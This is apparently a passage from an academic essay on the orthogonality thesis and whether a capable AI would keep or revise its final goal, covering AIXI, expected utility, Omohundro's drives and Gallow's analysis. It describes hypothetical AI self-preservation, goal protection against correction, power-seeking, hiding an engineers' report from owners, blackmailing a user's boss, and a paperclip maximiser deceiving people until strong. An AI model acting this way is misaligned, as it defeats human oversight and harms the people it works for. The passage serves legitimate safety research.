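These programs operate in video games, however, and Müller and Cannon's argument concerns what happens when a system starts to look beyond the game. Dung calls it an open question whether developers could use equally varied rewards to train a system to solve a broad range of complex real-world problems. If they could not, broad ability would limit which goals a system could have. He also notes that the final goal of a system trained by other methods is harder to identify. The evidence from reinforcement learning therefore supports Müller and Cannon's critics most firmly for game-playing programs, which are the least dangerous.

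### A gap in an argument

In 2021, Müller and Cannon were asked for their own account of why AI would not be an existential risk, and they answered that they had not claimed this. They said they had looked for the strongest argument for existential risk, found it inadequate, and tried but failed to repair it. At the end of the paper, they acknowledge that they could be wrong or that there might be another argument they had not considered. They also told one reader that they had understood the singularity claim to mean that superintelligent AI would definitely be out of human control, and that the argument might not need such a strong premise.

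The criticism has some force if it only points out a gap in the argument, because a defender does have to explain how an AI could look beyond its task while its goal stays fixed. But in the same discussion, the critics also repeated that purely instrumental intelligence would be very limited. A gap in someone else's argument is not evidence for that claim, which is about what AI can be like.

Cannon's *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* has since developed the point about relevance. He observes that the usual definitions describe intelligence as solving problems and leave out the ability to define what the problem is. An AI that was intelligent only in this sense might solve the problem it was given, but not in the relevant way, as when a machine told to solve climate change decides to get rid of people. Cannon proposes building AI that resembles humans more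 closely, including in having a body, so that it would come to share our sense of what is relevant. The chapter gives less reason to think that an AI without that sense would be weak, because a machine that removed humanity to stop global warming would have missed what people wanted but would have had to be extremely competent at everything else.

More recent work is divided on whether wide-ranging intelligence already includes judgment about ends. *Architectural Wisdom* calls a view close to Müller and Cannon's the "intelligence-completeness thesis". On this view, a truly intelligent agent looks further ahead, takes account of those it affects and avoids irreversible losses, because all of these affect its ability to achieve any goal. Wisdom would then be intelligence with more computing power and better data. The paper rejects this view partly because it would make the orthogonality thesis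 false, which will not persuade anyone who already doubts that thesis. A better answer is that an agent that takes account of people only because they might otherwise interfere is managing them, and could stop as soon as they were unable to interfere.

*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) treats the broader notion more favourably. It suggests that intelligence could include the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing, and describes hypothetical AI agents that dissent from the goals their designers give them. But it presents this as an alternative that developers might choose, and warns that the purely instrumental notion could lead to agents that optimise their designers' goals without being able to question them. If developers can choose between the two, an AI that looks far beyond its task need not be able to question it. Heylighen comes closer to denying that there is a choice. He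 argues that evolved intelligence is inherently value-laden, since what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This explains why animals and people have many values, but it leaves open what a system with a different history would need.

The charge of arbitrariness succeeds against the list of thoughts, because nobody could defend a rule that let an AI think about bribery but not about honour. But defenders of the orthogonality thesis can instead say that an AI may consider anything, and that a consideration influences what it does only by bearing on its final goal. Under this rule, the AI will study ethics whenever that helps it predict people, and its frame can grow without limit. The rule is not arbitrary, because it only states what it means to have a single final goal.

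The rule assumes that an AI's judgment of what is relevant can improve while its goal stays the same. This might be possible if designers specify the goal separately, but it might not be if the system learns what to want and what to notice from the same experience. The forum post *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* makes this point, crediting the researcher Jessica Taylor. It argues that beliefs and values "do not cleanly factor apart", so some of what we call an agent's values will shift as its thinking improves. Müller and Cannon could welcome this, but a goal can shift in this way without having failed any test of whether it was worth pursuing. The shift also need not favour humans. The post connects the direction of the shift with drives such as self-preservation, which are among the things that worry people about advanced AI.

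How an AI would apply the rule also remains an open question. In the 2021 discussion, Müller and Cannon said that people who appeal to instrumental intelligence should explain in more detail what it would be in the machines that developers are actually creating, which seems fair. The general cannot examine every fact about the battlefield before she decides to withdraw, and an AI with the whole world as its frame would have far more to ignore. Saying that it attends to whatever bears on winning does not explain how it would find those things in time.

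## Planning far ahead with a fixed goal

A general deciding whether to withdraw needs a way to compare a loss today with a gain next year. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has a standard method for such comparisons. The method takes the agent's final goal as given and shows exactly where a long plan uses that goal, and whether any step requires the agent to evaluate the goal itself.

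### Expected utility and derived value

A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. To find the expected utility of an action, one multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, and Σ means summing over all outcomes. According to the theory, a rational agent takes the action with the highest expected utility. A 30 percent chance of 100 units of utility has an expected utility of 30, so the agent would choose it over a certain 20. Müller and Cannon point out that the theory describes how people should decide, and that people often decide otherwise.

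Most plans involve a series of choices, each of which affects the options available later. The mathematician Richard Bellman developed a way to handle this in the 1950s, and *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) places his equations at the heart of the theory of sequential decisions. The value of a state is the most that an agent can expect to gain from that point onwards:

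V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

In state s, the agent scores each action a by adding its immediate reward, r(s, a), to the average value of the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities. It then picks the action with the highest total. The value of a state is defined recursively, because it depends on the values of the states that might follow. If the plan has a last year, the agent can calculate the values for that year first and work backwards.

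The final goal enters only through r, the immediate gain. If a Go program's only goal is winning, money in the bank gains it nothing today. But a state in which it has money may still be more valuable than one without, because it could use the money for a bribe. If nobody will take a bribe, and money has no other use, that added value disappears. The value of money to this program, like that of every other subgoal, comes entirely from the value of winning.

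An agent can also come to value its own survival in this way. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes an agent choosing between two actions. The first always gives a reward of 1. The second gives 2, but each time there is a one in two chance that everything ends before the reward arrives. Rewards count for half as much with each round. Always taking the safe action is worth 1 and always taking the risky one is worth 2/3, so an agent that cares only about reward will avoid the action that might end its existence.

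### A subgoal adopted and dropped

A program that runs a factory might have one final goal, to make as many units as possible in ten years. If it starts producing now, it will make 10 units a year, or 100 in all. It could instead spend the first three years building a better plant and make nothing in the meantime. With probability 0.8, the new plant will work and yield 40 units a year for the remaining seven years, or 280. Otherwise it will yield only 10 a year, or 70. The expected total is 0.8 × 280 + 0.2 × 70 = 238 units, which is more than 100, so the program starts building the new plant.

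Two years later, engineers find a fault in the design, and the chance that the new plant will work falls to 0.02. If the program continues, it will spend another year building, and its expected output after that will be 0.02 × 280 + 0.98 × 70 = 74.2 units. The program quits because it can then produce 10 units a year for the remaining eight years, for a total of 80.

The program gave up 20 units to work on a new plant, then abandoned the plant as soon as the numbers changed. For two years, an observer might have thought the plant was its main goal, but it used the same measure of success throughout. It never had to evaluate whether the units were worth making.

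The program also uses the calculation to decide how persistent to be. At the outset, the plant is worth building only if its chance of working is above 1 in 7. After two years of work, it is worth finishing if the chance is above 1 in 21, because those two years are gone either way and only one more is needed.

The program can even plan for the possibility of changing course. Suppose it is told at the start that a test after two years will show either that the plant is certain to work or that its chance of working is only 0.02. For the overall chance to be 0.8, the good result must have a probability of about 0.796. Since the program would quit after a bad result, the plan's expected value is about 0.796 × 280 + 0.204 × 80, or 239.2 units, slightly more than the 238 expected if the program had to continue whatever the result.

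The general makes the same kind of judgment when she gives up a battle to win the war. But the model assumes that a capable agent's goal stays fixed, so the mathematics does not show that it would. Müller and Cannon quote the philosopher O. B. Vassend, who finds it puzzling that the literature has neglected the possibility of updating a utility function. He says the formal theory allows an agent to revise its utilities and leave its probabilities alone.

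### AIXI, the ideal agent with a fixed goal

The factory program had the great advantage of knowing all the relevant probabilities. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) described an ideal agent, AIXI, that starts without any such knowledge. AIXI acts and collects rewards in the same way as the agents in Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence.

AIXI considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. It starts by giving more weight to environments that shorter programs can describe, and adjusts the weights as observations come in. At each step, it chooses the action with the highest expected total reward across all these environments. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI* that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no other agent can do better on average over all the environments, weighted in the same way, though one might do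 better in a particular environment. AIXI therefore gets the highest possible score on Legg and Hutter's measure.

AIXI has an extremely wide frame. If a power cut or a corrupt official could affect its rewards, some of the programs it considers will include that possibility. But it cannot decide that the rewards are not worth having. Hutter designed it this way because humans would eventually be the environment that supplies the rewards, and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong".

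The arrangement may not keep humans in charge. Wyeth and Hutter note that AIXI would arguably seek power, even to its creators' detriment, whatever form of reward they chose. They extend the model to agents with goals other than reward, allowing any continuous utility function over the agent's whole history. Continuous roughly means that the utility can be estimated ever more closely as the history gets longer. They prove that a best policy exists for every such function. For ideal agents, this comes close to a mathematical version of the orthogonality thesis, because agents with a vast range of goals can use the same method of prediction.

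In the 2021 online discussion of Müller and Cannon's paper, one reader offered a version of AIXI as a straightforward counterexample, arguing that it is undoubtedly superintelligent and that its goal is perfectly stable. Another reader objected that AIXI cannot show that an agent could reason about its goals without changing them, because AIXI cannot reason about goals at all. Müller and Cannon make a related point in their paper, crediting Joshua Fox and Carl Shulman with the observation that AIXI cannot revise its reward function.

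The objection is fair if the question is what a reflective agent would do. But Müller and Cannon also doubt that an agent with purely instrumental intelligence could escape human control, and AIXI is such an agent. AIXI can also reason about goals to some extent. Its possible worlds include people, so it could predict how a philosophy seminar would argue about whether rewards matter, and it could join in if doing so increased its reward. But it would never act on the conclusion for its own sake. As a mathematical ideal, AIXI shows that an agent can, without contradiction, be supremely good at reaching a goal and unable to criticise it.

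AIXI is much weaker evidence about agents that could exist, because it is uncomputable. No program could work out its choices exactly, however fast the computer. Hutter's computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs up to a length l and limits how long each may run to a time t. Its computing time grows in proportion to t × 2^l. For an l of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters of text, 2^l is roughly 10^301. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) describes a more practical approximation that samples possible futures instead of examining them all, and reports promising results. But Genewein and colleagues say that turning the theory into algorithms that work at scale remains elusive.

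AIXI is also uncomputable, so it is not part of any of the worlds it considers, which matters for self-preservation. It can allow for the possibility that its rewards will stop, but it cannot represent itself as a machine in a building that people could enter. Nor can it properly model a rival AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that if the environment contains another AIXI, the true environment is no longer among those the first one considers, and the usual proofs about its performance no longer apply. Genewein and colleagues report that recent work has extended the theory to deal with both problems, but the original AIXI is a poor model of an AI that has to protect its hardware and deal with competitors.

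### Too many possibilities

AIXI doesn't need a sense of relevance because it can consider everything. A real agent has to judge what is relevant without considering everything, and the difficulty of doing this is called the frame problem. In his August 2026 paper, Heylighen bases his case against the orthogonality thesis on the claim that this problem would defeat any agent with a single utility function.

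He gives the example of chess, which has about 30 possible moves per turn and lasts about 60 turns. That allows 30^60 sequences, or about 4 × 10^88, more than the number of particles in the universe. Planning in the real world is harder because there is no complete list of possible moves. An AI that tried to maximise paperclip production by eliminating every potential obstacle would have to consider hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs, nesting birds and much else, and find the best strategy against each. The strategies would also interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal keeps termites away but leads to rust. Faster computers would not help enough, because the number of combinations grows exponentially.

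According to Heylighen, living things cope because evolution has given them many separate values. He uses the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors" for internal mechanisms that stand in for natural selection. For example, a bitter taste can make an animal spit out a poisonous berry before the poison kills it. Such mechanisms respond to different aspects of a situation, and no single score combines them. A hungry person eats freely, but remembers wanting to lose weight once the hunger fades. An animal approaching food may run away when it hears a twig crack. Because these values compete, they also keep each other from going to extremes.

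Heylighen thinks language models avoid being overwhelmed by the number of possibilities because the values they pick up from human writing let them go straight to plausible continuations. He concludes that intelligence and values cannot be separated. If a company forced a model to maximise one utility function, the model would become less flexible and creative, and the possibilities would overwhelm it again.

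If this is right, it is a more serious problem for the argument for risk than Müller and Cannon's objection, because an agent with one overriding goal could not navigate the world.

His argument is convincing as a case against exhaustive search. But to overpower humanity, an agent needs only a plan that is good enough to work against people, who can't examine all the possibilities either. A builder can put up a factory without listing every creature that might nest in the roof, and can deal with any that do. Genewein and colleagues similarly point out that the limits complexity theory places on superintelligence often apply to the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well with far less computation.

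Computers have long played chess better than people, for example, without examining 10^88 sequences. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from the late 2010s, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. It used a neural network to estimate how good a position was and which moves deserved attention, and looked ahead along the promising lines. Its estimates of how good positions were approximate V in Bellman's equation. AlphaZero learned its many judgments about positions from the results of games, so all of them served a single goal. It had nothing like a separate fear of losing its queen, which an evolved player might have.

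Heylighen accepts that rules of thumb can make a search manageable, but says they usually depend on knowledge of a particular type of problem. AlphaZero is partial evidence for this. It had exact rules, and each game had a clear result. It could also play as many practice games as its computers allowed, but nobody can fight the same war thousands of times to learn which positions tend to lead to victory.

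An AI could instead learn what is relevant by learning to predict. Genewein and colleagues suggest that training a large model on internet text may be a limited approximation of AIXI's method of prediction, to which developers could add planning. The planner would supply the goal and use the model to predict what is likely to happen. They consider it an open question how closely existing AI agents fit this description, and they note that current models still struggle to plan robustly. Their suggestion offers a way for an AI to use broad knowledge in pursuit of a goal that came from a different source, though it does not refute Heylighen.

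Heylighen's own examples also make it doubtful that a language model's values are inseparable from its knowledge. He is sure that no model would suggest making paperclips from human flesh, but he also imagines one trying to save a user from being fired by finding evidence to blackmail the user's boss. He recommends safeguards against this, which would be unnecessary if learning what is plausible also ensured that a model acted ethically. A sense of what is plausible rules out absurd plans more reliably than wicked ones, because a wicked plan can be plausible. Blackmail is a plausible way to save a job, and people have written about it at length.

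### When a shortcut becomes a goal

AlphaZero's example shows that an agent can rely on countless evaluative judgments without having countless final goals. Those judgments remain means if the agent sets them aside when they stop helping it reach its goal. For example, a chess program may rate its queen very highly and still sacrifice it when it finds a forced win, because the queen was only a means to winning.

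Suppose instead that the factory program's designers had trained it on thousands of simulated factories in which finishing a new plant nearly always increased output. It might then have learned to finish whatever it had started, and would have kept building after the engineers found the fault. This could be just a bad habit, which the program would drop once it noticed that finishing the plant would mean fewer units. But if it knew this and hid the engineers' report from the owners so that it could finish anyway, it would be hard to deny that finishing the plant had become one of its goals.

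The same distinction applies to curiosity. Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI explores only as long as it expects the information to bring more reward later. Developers can also reward an agent for gaining information itself, and it may then keep exploring when this no longer serves any other purpose. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) discusses this kind of curiosity and other built-in drives that can guide an agent without an external reward. One of them is "empowerment", which leads an agent to seek as much control over its environment as possible.

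Heylighen's conclusion offers limited reassurance. Even if an agent needs many built-in values to cope with an open-ended world, those values need not include concern for people. A drive for control could help with many tasks, and it could make the agent more dangerous than the factory program, which has no reason to gather more power than helps it make units.

Humans are evidence that shortcuts can turn into goals. Heylighen describes our liking for sweet things as a stand-in for fitness, since sweet food tends to be rich in calories. Yet people can enjoy a sweetener they know has no calories, and few try to have as many descendants as possible. Evolution selected for fitness but produced creatures that care about other things. Training might do the same to AI systems, though the comparison does not prove it. Evolution had no means of giving animals an explicit goal, whereas developers can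 state one and build a planner that checks each shortcut against it.

If capable AI systems ended up with many final goals, Müller and Cannon's position would gain some support, because these systems would have conflicts between their goals to reflect on. But they could settle those conflicts without giving any weight to human interests. Heylighen himself warns that AI agents able to copy themselves and compete for electricity could evolve values that conflict with ours. People also have many competing values, yet they have taken control of most other animals' habitats.

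## Whether reflection would leave the final goal in place

A lawyer considering leaving her career to paint can weigh painting against other things she cares about, such as her income and free time. An AI with a single final goal could judge a replacement only by that goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) concluded that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from change.

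### Judging a new goal by the old one

Omohundro imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who could alter the agent so that it enjoys burning them. The agent can foresee that after the change it would destroy the books it now wants to protect. That would be terrible by its present goal, so it will go to great lengths to stop the arsonist. Omohundro calls such tendencies "drives" because he expects advanced AI systems of any design to have them unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

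Bostrom likewise argues that an agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if its future self still has that goal. For software, he regards keeping the goal as even more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself loses little when one copy disappears, as long as the others share its goal.

Häggström's paperclip maximiser uses the same reasoning when it turns down ecosystem preservation. In symbols, it changes its goal only if

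EU(change) > EU(keep)

where both sides use its present utility function. A new goal would have to produce more of what the old goal favours.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan, Daswani and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways an agent could score possible futures. An agent that scores each future by the goal it will have at that time has a reason to adopt a trivially easy goal, such as one that gives every outcome the top score. An agent that ignores the effects of changing itself may change its goal by accident. Only an agent that foresees those effects and scores them by its present goal will reliably avoid harmful changes. Omohundro and Bostrom assume this last type, which is a natural design for a planner but not the only possible one.

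### Changing the goal to serve it

Sometimes an agent can achieve more of its goal by giving it up. Häggström imagines that a more powerful AI, which wants to preserve ecosystems, captures the paperclip maximiser and can read its source code. The captor threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip it comes across unless the maximiser adopts ecosystem preservation as its own goal. If the maximiser agrees, the captor will make and maintain 10^17 paperclips. Agreeing would result in more paperclips, so the maximiser rewrites its goal.

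Häggström notes that this result depends on how the AI makes decisions. The two classical theories of rational choice recommend giving in to blackmail. Functional decision theory, a newer and disputed proposal, seems to recommend refusing. It tells an agent to choose the best policy given that others can predict it, and others have less reason to blackmail an agent that predictably never gives in.

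An AI might also change its goal without being threatened. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that alters its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes others more willing to deal with it. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) analyses this kind of case using a game between an AI and a woman called Alice. The AI does better if Alice is nice to it, so it promises to reward her if she is. But once she has been nice, the AI gains nothing by rewarding her, and Alice is mean because she foresees this.

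Suppose the AI gains 10 units if Alice is nice and loses 3 by giving her the promised reward. Alice won't be nice if she can't trust the promise, and the AI then gets nothing. If the AI first visibly changes its utility function so that breaking its word would lose it 5 units, giving the reward becomes the better choice. Alice can then trust it, and the AI gains 7 units by its original utility function. A reputation for honesty could sometimes make the promise credible too, but Miller and colleagues doubt that it would always be enough. An AI that could regain people's trust by rewriting itself would lose less by cheating them, so they would have less reason to rely on its reputation.

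An AI would usually change its own final goal only if three conditions hold. It must expect the change to serve its old goal, it must care how other agents treat it, and those agents must be able to at least partly observe its goal.

Miller and colleagues illustrate the conditions with a story. A paperclip maximiser realises that its programmers will probably turn it off. They would not believe a promise to look after them, so it changes its goal to give their desires as much weight as paperclips. It later gives a third of the weight to human flourishing, and it rewrites its code to make its goals easier to read. When it becomes powerful enough to turn everyone into paperclips, it no longer wants to. But it searches its code for a hidden switch that its earlier self might have left to restore the old goal.

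Miller and colleagues distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. The strong version is that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence is compatible with more or less any final goal. The weak version is only that for more or less any such pair, there is some environment in which the two are compatible. Because how an AI changes its goal depends on how well it understands the other agents, their cases count against the strong version, but not against the weak one.

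The weak version is enough to allow for a dangerous AI. An AI that is by far the most powerful agent need not care how others treat it, and Miller and colleagues accept that orthogonality fully holds for such an AI. The AI in their story spared humanity because it had changed its goal while it was weak. It would have served its original goal even better by deceiving people until it was strong. Whether bargaining protects humanity therefore depends on how well people can tell what an AI's goals are before it stops needing people.

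Häggström's argument that an AI would keep its final goal and his examples of an AI changing it use the same calculation, which is whether the change would serve the current goal. Neither requires the AI to criticise that goal. The paperclip maximiser considers only how to get more paperclips, never whether they are worth making.

### The timing problem

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to keep its goal at all. They distinguish means-rationality, which is adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for reasons. Those who worry about superintelligence usually assume only the first. The argument runs roughly as follows:

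1. Means-rationality requires an agent to take the necessary means to the goals it has.
2. An agent that drops a goal does not fail at that goal while it still has it. Any failure comes later.
3. By then it no longer has the goal, so means-rationality doesn't require it to do anything for that goal.
4. There is therefore no time at which dropping the goal makes the agent fail to take a required means to a goal it has.

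In a simplified version of one of their examples, Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing the button, then leaves the wall half finished on the second day. She works towards the goal while she has it, and by the second day she no longer has it, so leaving the wall unfinished doesn't conflict with anything she wants.

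The obvious reply is that Marian made her mistake on the first day, when she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that it would not be unless she pressed the button. Southan and colleagues answer that a goal is an unusual sort of means. If Marian had thrown away her paint, she would have woken up wanting to finish the wall and unable to do so, whereas if she loses the goal, she will never have a goal and lack what she needs to achieve it. Critics respond that means-rationality is about taking the means one's goals require, and that an agent can violate it before anything has gone wrong.

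Marian can be compared with a dying father who wants his young children to have enough money and knows they will get nothing unless he signs a document today. If he doesn't sign, the failure will come when he is dead and has no goals, but he would still clearly be neglecting the means to what he wants. Southan and colleagues could reply that he never abandons his goal, whereas Marian does. But the second premise was supposed to matter because the agent no longer has the goal when the failure comes, and that is also true of the father.

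The argument is more convincing for goals that matter to an agent only as long as it has them. Someone might plan to play tennis on Saturday because she expects to feel like it. If she stops feeling like it on Friday, she loses nothing. A parent, however, wants her child to be safe even if she herself later stops caring. The paperclip maximiser in arguments for catastrophe resembles the parent, because it wants paperclips to exist, not merely to satisfy whatever desire it has at the time.

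An AI could have goals more like the tennis player's, which would make it less likely to resist correction. But designers would have to specify such goals carefully, because an agent that just judged the future by whatever goals it had later would have a reason to give itself goals that are easy to achieve.

Southan and colleagues' argument, if it succeeds, shows only that dropping a goal is not instrumentally irrational. They don't predict that an AI would drop one. That conclusion would help Müller and Cannon a little by removing one reason to think that reflection must leave a goal in place, but it doesn't supply a motive for change. An AI with no second goal and no concern for reasons to choose one end over another would be free to abandon its goal but would have nothing to gain by it.

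### What rationality requires and what an AI would do

The danger to humanity depends on what an AI does, and neither side can settle that by winning the argument about what rationality requires. An AI might keep its goal even if rationality does not require it to, because its designers built it to score every plan by that goal or gave it no way to change its own code. It might also lose a goal that it had every reason to keep. Its developers might retrain it, an error might occur when it copies itself, or its goal might shift during a long task without its noticing.

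In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asks what we could predict about a superintelligent agent, Sia, if we knew nothing about her desires. He represents her desires with a utility function over possible worlds and treats the numbers it assigns as random. Each world's number has the same expected value, is as likely to be above that value as below it by any given amount, and is independent of the others.

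In one of his examples, Sia will choose between two prizes, a and b, but before that she must decide whether to keep her current desires. If she changes them, she will choose a. Suppose first that she cares only about the prize. If she now prefers a, she will get it either way. If she prefers b, she can get it only by keeping her desires. Keeping them never gets her a worse prize, and half the time it gets her a better one.

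Sia might also care whether her desires change, so she would value winning prize a with new desires differently from winning it with her old ones. She then compares the value of getting a after the change with the higher of the values of getting a or b without it. The higher of two random values will usually exceed a third, so she is more likely than not to keep her desires. If all three values come from the same distribution, each is equally likely to be the highest, so the probability that she keeps her desires is two in three. With ten prizes to choose from, it would be ten in eleven.

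This does not hold for every decision. Gallow describes a case in which Sia wants only to push the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pushing it makes her want to push the right button instead, and pushing that one changes her desire back, so she can't begin to satisfy her desire without losing it. Gallow has no natural way to say how often a superintelligence would face each kind of decision, so he does not calculate an overall probability that it would keep its desires.

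He also makes an assumption that favours preservation. When Sia imagines having new desires, she evaluates the consequences by her present ones. Southan and colleagues say rationality does not require this, so his result does not answer their argument. It does show that agents who plan this way will tend to keep their desires, even bizarre ones, so goal preservation is a reasonable expectation for them but is not guaranteed.

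Gallow finds no similar general bias towards survival or gathering resources. An AI that wanted to keep its desires might prevent people from shutting it down to change those desires, and might see humanity as a lasting threat to them. But people could also be useful to it, depending on what it wanted. He concludes that his results give at most weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default.

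### Goals too vague to apply

The goals discussed so far have been clear enough to use for comparing outcomes. A paperclip maximiser's goal is nearly that clear, though the maximiser would still have to decide whether a clip too small to hold paper counts. Most human goals are much vaguer. In *Deliberation and Practical Reason* (1975), the philosopher David Wiggins gave the examples of wanting a satisfying profession or an interesting holiday. Someone planning a holiday has to work out what would count as an interesting one before she can look for ways to have it.

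Aurel Kolnai argued in *Deliberation Is of Ends* (1962) that people deliberate about their ends and not only about means. *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* attributes to him the stronger view that all genuinely practical reasoning is about ends. On this view, working out how to get something is factual reasoning about what causes what, and only the question of which ends to pursue is practical.

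In *Practical Reasoning about Final Ends* (1994), Henry Richardson gives an account of how such deliberation works. A person makes a vague end more specific by adding details such as when, where and how to pursue it. The result is still a version of the original end, because whatever satisfies it also satisfies the original. She chooses between possible versions by how well they fit her other ends and beliefs. Someone who wants to help the poor might decide to teach adults to read because she values education and lives near a prison that needs teachers.

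Suppose developers give an AI the final goal of making people healthy. It could interpret this as making people live as long as possible, feel as well as possible, or have as few diagnosed illnesses as possible. The last reading might be the easiest to satisfy, because the AI could close the clinics that diagnose illnesses. The word "healthy" does not specify how to trade a longer life against a more comfortable one, so something else has to determine that.

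An AI with a vague final goal could settle on a reading of it without judging which end is worth pursuing. Its designers could tell it to use whatever reading they had in mind, which would make interpretation a factual question about the designers. They could also give it a default reading, or it could pick one at random. Richardson's method would be harder for it to use, because an agent with a single vague goal has no other ends for a reading to fit with. People often evaluate an end in the course of specifying it, but an AI could specify one in cruder ways.

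A crude reading could make an AI less useful to people without making it less dangerous. The AI might also put off choosing a reading. It could start acquiring more money, computing power and freedom from interference before it knew what health was, because these would help it to extend lives, make them more comfortable or reduce the number of diagnoses. This fits Gallow's finding that randomly chosen desires favour options that leave more choices open later, although he warns that favouring such options is not the same as a bias towards power.

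Vagueness could also make an agent ineffective. Sergio Tenenbaum's theory of instrumental rationality covers ends that take time to achieve and have no sharp boundaries. *Rational Powers in Action III* gives the example of baking a cake, during which not everything the baker does is a means to the cake. *Rational Powers and Inaction* points out that someone can be getting in shape without ever ending up in shape, and raises the concern that such an end rarely requires tangible progress. An AI that only had to be "improving health" in this loose sense might do very little. It would need a more definite standard of success, though not necessarily a wise one, to be a serious opponent.

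### Learning what matters in a new situation

Elijah Millgram's *Practical Induction* (1997) argues more directly that fixed ends limit competence. Millgram's pure instrumentalist reasons only about how to satisfy desires it already has. It may do well in familiar surroundings, where its desires suit the circumstances. In new surroundings, it will come across things it has no useful desires about, and it has no way to learn that they matter. People do learn this. Someone who takes a job for the salary may find the work dull and her colleagues' company unexpectedly important, and may draw a general lesson about what to look for in a job. Millgram thinks pleasure and displeasure are part of the evidence for such lessons.

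This explains well why people would do badly with a fixed list of desires, but it applies less clearly to an AI whose goal covers new situations. The factory program, whose goal was to make as many units as possible, could respond to a new material by working out how it would affect output, without needing to find out whether the material mattered for its own sake.

Whether the instrumentalist copes badly also depends on the standard. If it never discovers the value of friendship, it may have a poor life in our eyes, but it would not be failing at its own goal. Millgram's argument would support Müller and Cannon only if it showed that the instrumentalist also does worse at the things needed to defeat an opponent. The instrumentalist might do worse if the only way to learn which features of a new situation deserve attention were to start caring about them for their own sake. Chess programs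 that learn to evaluate positions suggest otherwise for closed games, but Millgram's argument is strongest in situations so new that past success provides no guide.

### When the goal no longer fits the world

An AI's goal might also fail to cover new situations because of the terms its designers used to state it. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considered agents whose utility functions refer to things in their own model of the world. If such an agent replaces its model with a better one, those things may not appear in the new model. If they don't, the agent cannot use its goal to plan until it finds a way to restate the goal in terms of the new model.

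Suppose an AI's final goal is to keep as many lakes clean as possible, and its map shows five. A better survey reveals that a channel joins two of them and that a third is a marsh that floods each spring. The AI could now count five, four or three lakes, depending on how it treats the channel and the marsh. Its old goal doesn't settle which count is right, because the old map showed all five simply as lakes.

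De Blanc explored ways to make the translation automatic. For simple models with a finite number of states, an AI could map old states to new ones so that matching states respond to actions as similarly as possible, and then carry the old values across. It could do this without considering whether its goal was worth pursuing. But two mappings might fit about equally well and lead to different actions. The designers would need another rule for choosing between them, and they might not foresee every case.

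People face the same difficulty. A man who wants above all to save his soul may come to believe that souls don't exist. He might then try to become a better person, look after his mental health or give up the project. Each would preserve part of what he cared about, but none is just a more specific version of saving his soul. He has to decide which part mattered, and in doing so he partly decides what to want.

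The argument for goal preservation has a gap. It assumes that an agent can use its present goal to score every future it might choose, but an AI cannot score futures it does not yet have the concepts to describe. It could refuse to update its model of the world, but then its predictions would get worse. It could adopt in advance a rule for translating its goal into new concepts, but it would have to choose that rule using its present understanding, and it might later regret the choice if it still held enough of its old goal.

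An AI can apply a fixed goal to a new case without adding to the goal if it comes with a rule that covers the case, or if all the plausible readings recommend the same action. Otherwise interpreting the goal adds something to it. Whether the result counts as the same goal is partly a question of definition, but the change could be large in practice. A highly competent AI would probably go through more such changes than a less competent one, since it would revise its picture of the world more often. Müller and Cannon can therefore say that great competence makes a fixed goal harder to keep unchanged, but not that this must result from asking whether the goal is good.

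### Where changing goals might settle

If an AI's goals do change, they may eventually stop changing. A goal is stable if an agent that has it would keep it after reflecting on it in its present circumstances. Omohundro and Bostrom hold that nearly every final goal is stable, so an AI would keep roughly the goal it started with. In Gallow's case of the two buttons, neither goal is stable and the agent alternates between them. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs in fierce competition with their equals would converge on almost the same goal, one that helped them survive by influencing each other. Even an AI that began as a paperclip maximiser would then give little weight to paperclips.

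There could also be several stable goals, with the starting point determining which one an AI reaches. As an illustration, take an AI that cares about both people and paperclips, and suppose that whenever it reflects on conflicts between them, the stronger concern gains at the expense of the weaker. Let the ratio between the two weights be squared each time:

r′ = r²

If the weights are exactly equal, r is 1 and stays there. If the AI starts with 51 percent of the weight on people and 49 percent on paperclips, then after eight rounds of reflection more than 99.9 percent is on people, and the reverse happens if it starts with the percentages swapped. Someone who examined these two AIs at the start would have found them nearly identical, but each ends up with an almost single-minded goal that further reflection will only reinforce.

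Nobody knows whether the goals of real AI systems would behave like this. But the example shows how an AI could reflect on conflicts between its goals and revise them, as people do, without becoming any safer for humanity. Reflection would lead every capable AI to the same benign goal only if something drew them all towards it, whatever goals they started with. Moral truths might do this if knowing them were enough to motivate any agent.

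## Whether knowing what is good would change what an AI pursues

Someone who comes to believe that eating meat is wrong may stop eating it even though she still enjoys it. If moral beliefs affected every mind this way, a paperclip maximiser that learned enough ethics would give up making paperclips, even though this would be disastrous for its old goal. Häggström doubts that they do, but he concedes that if they did, most of his reply to Müller and Cannon would fail.

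### Truth, knowledge and motivation

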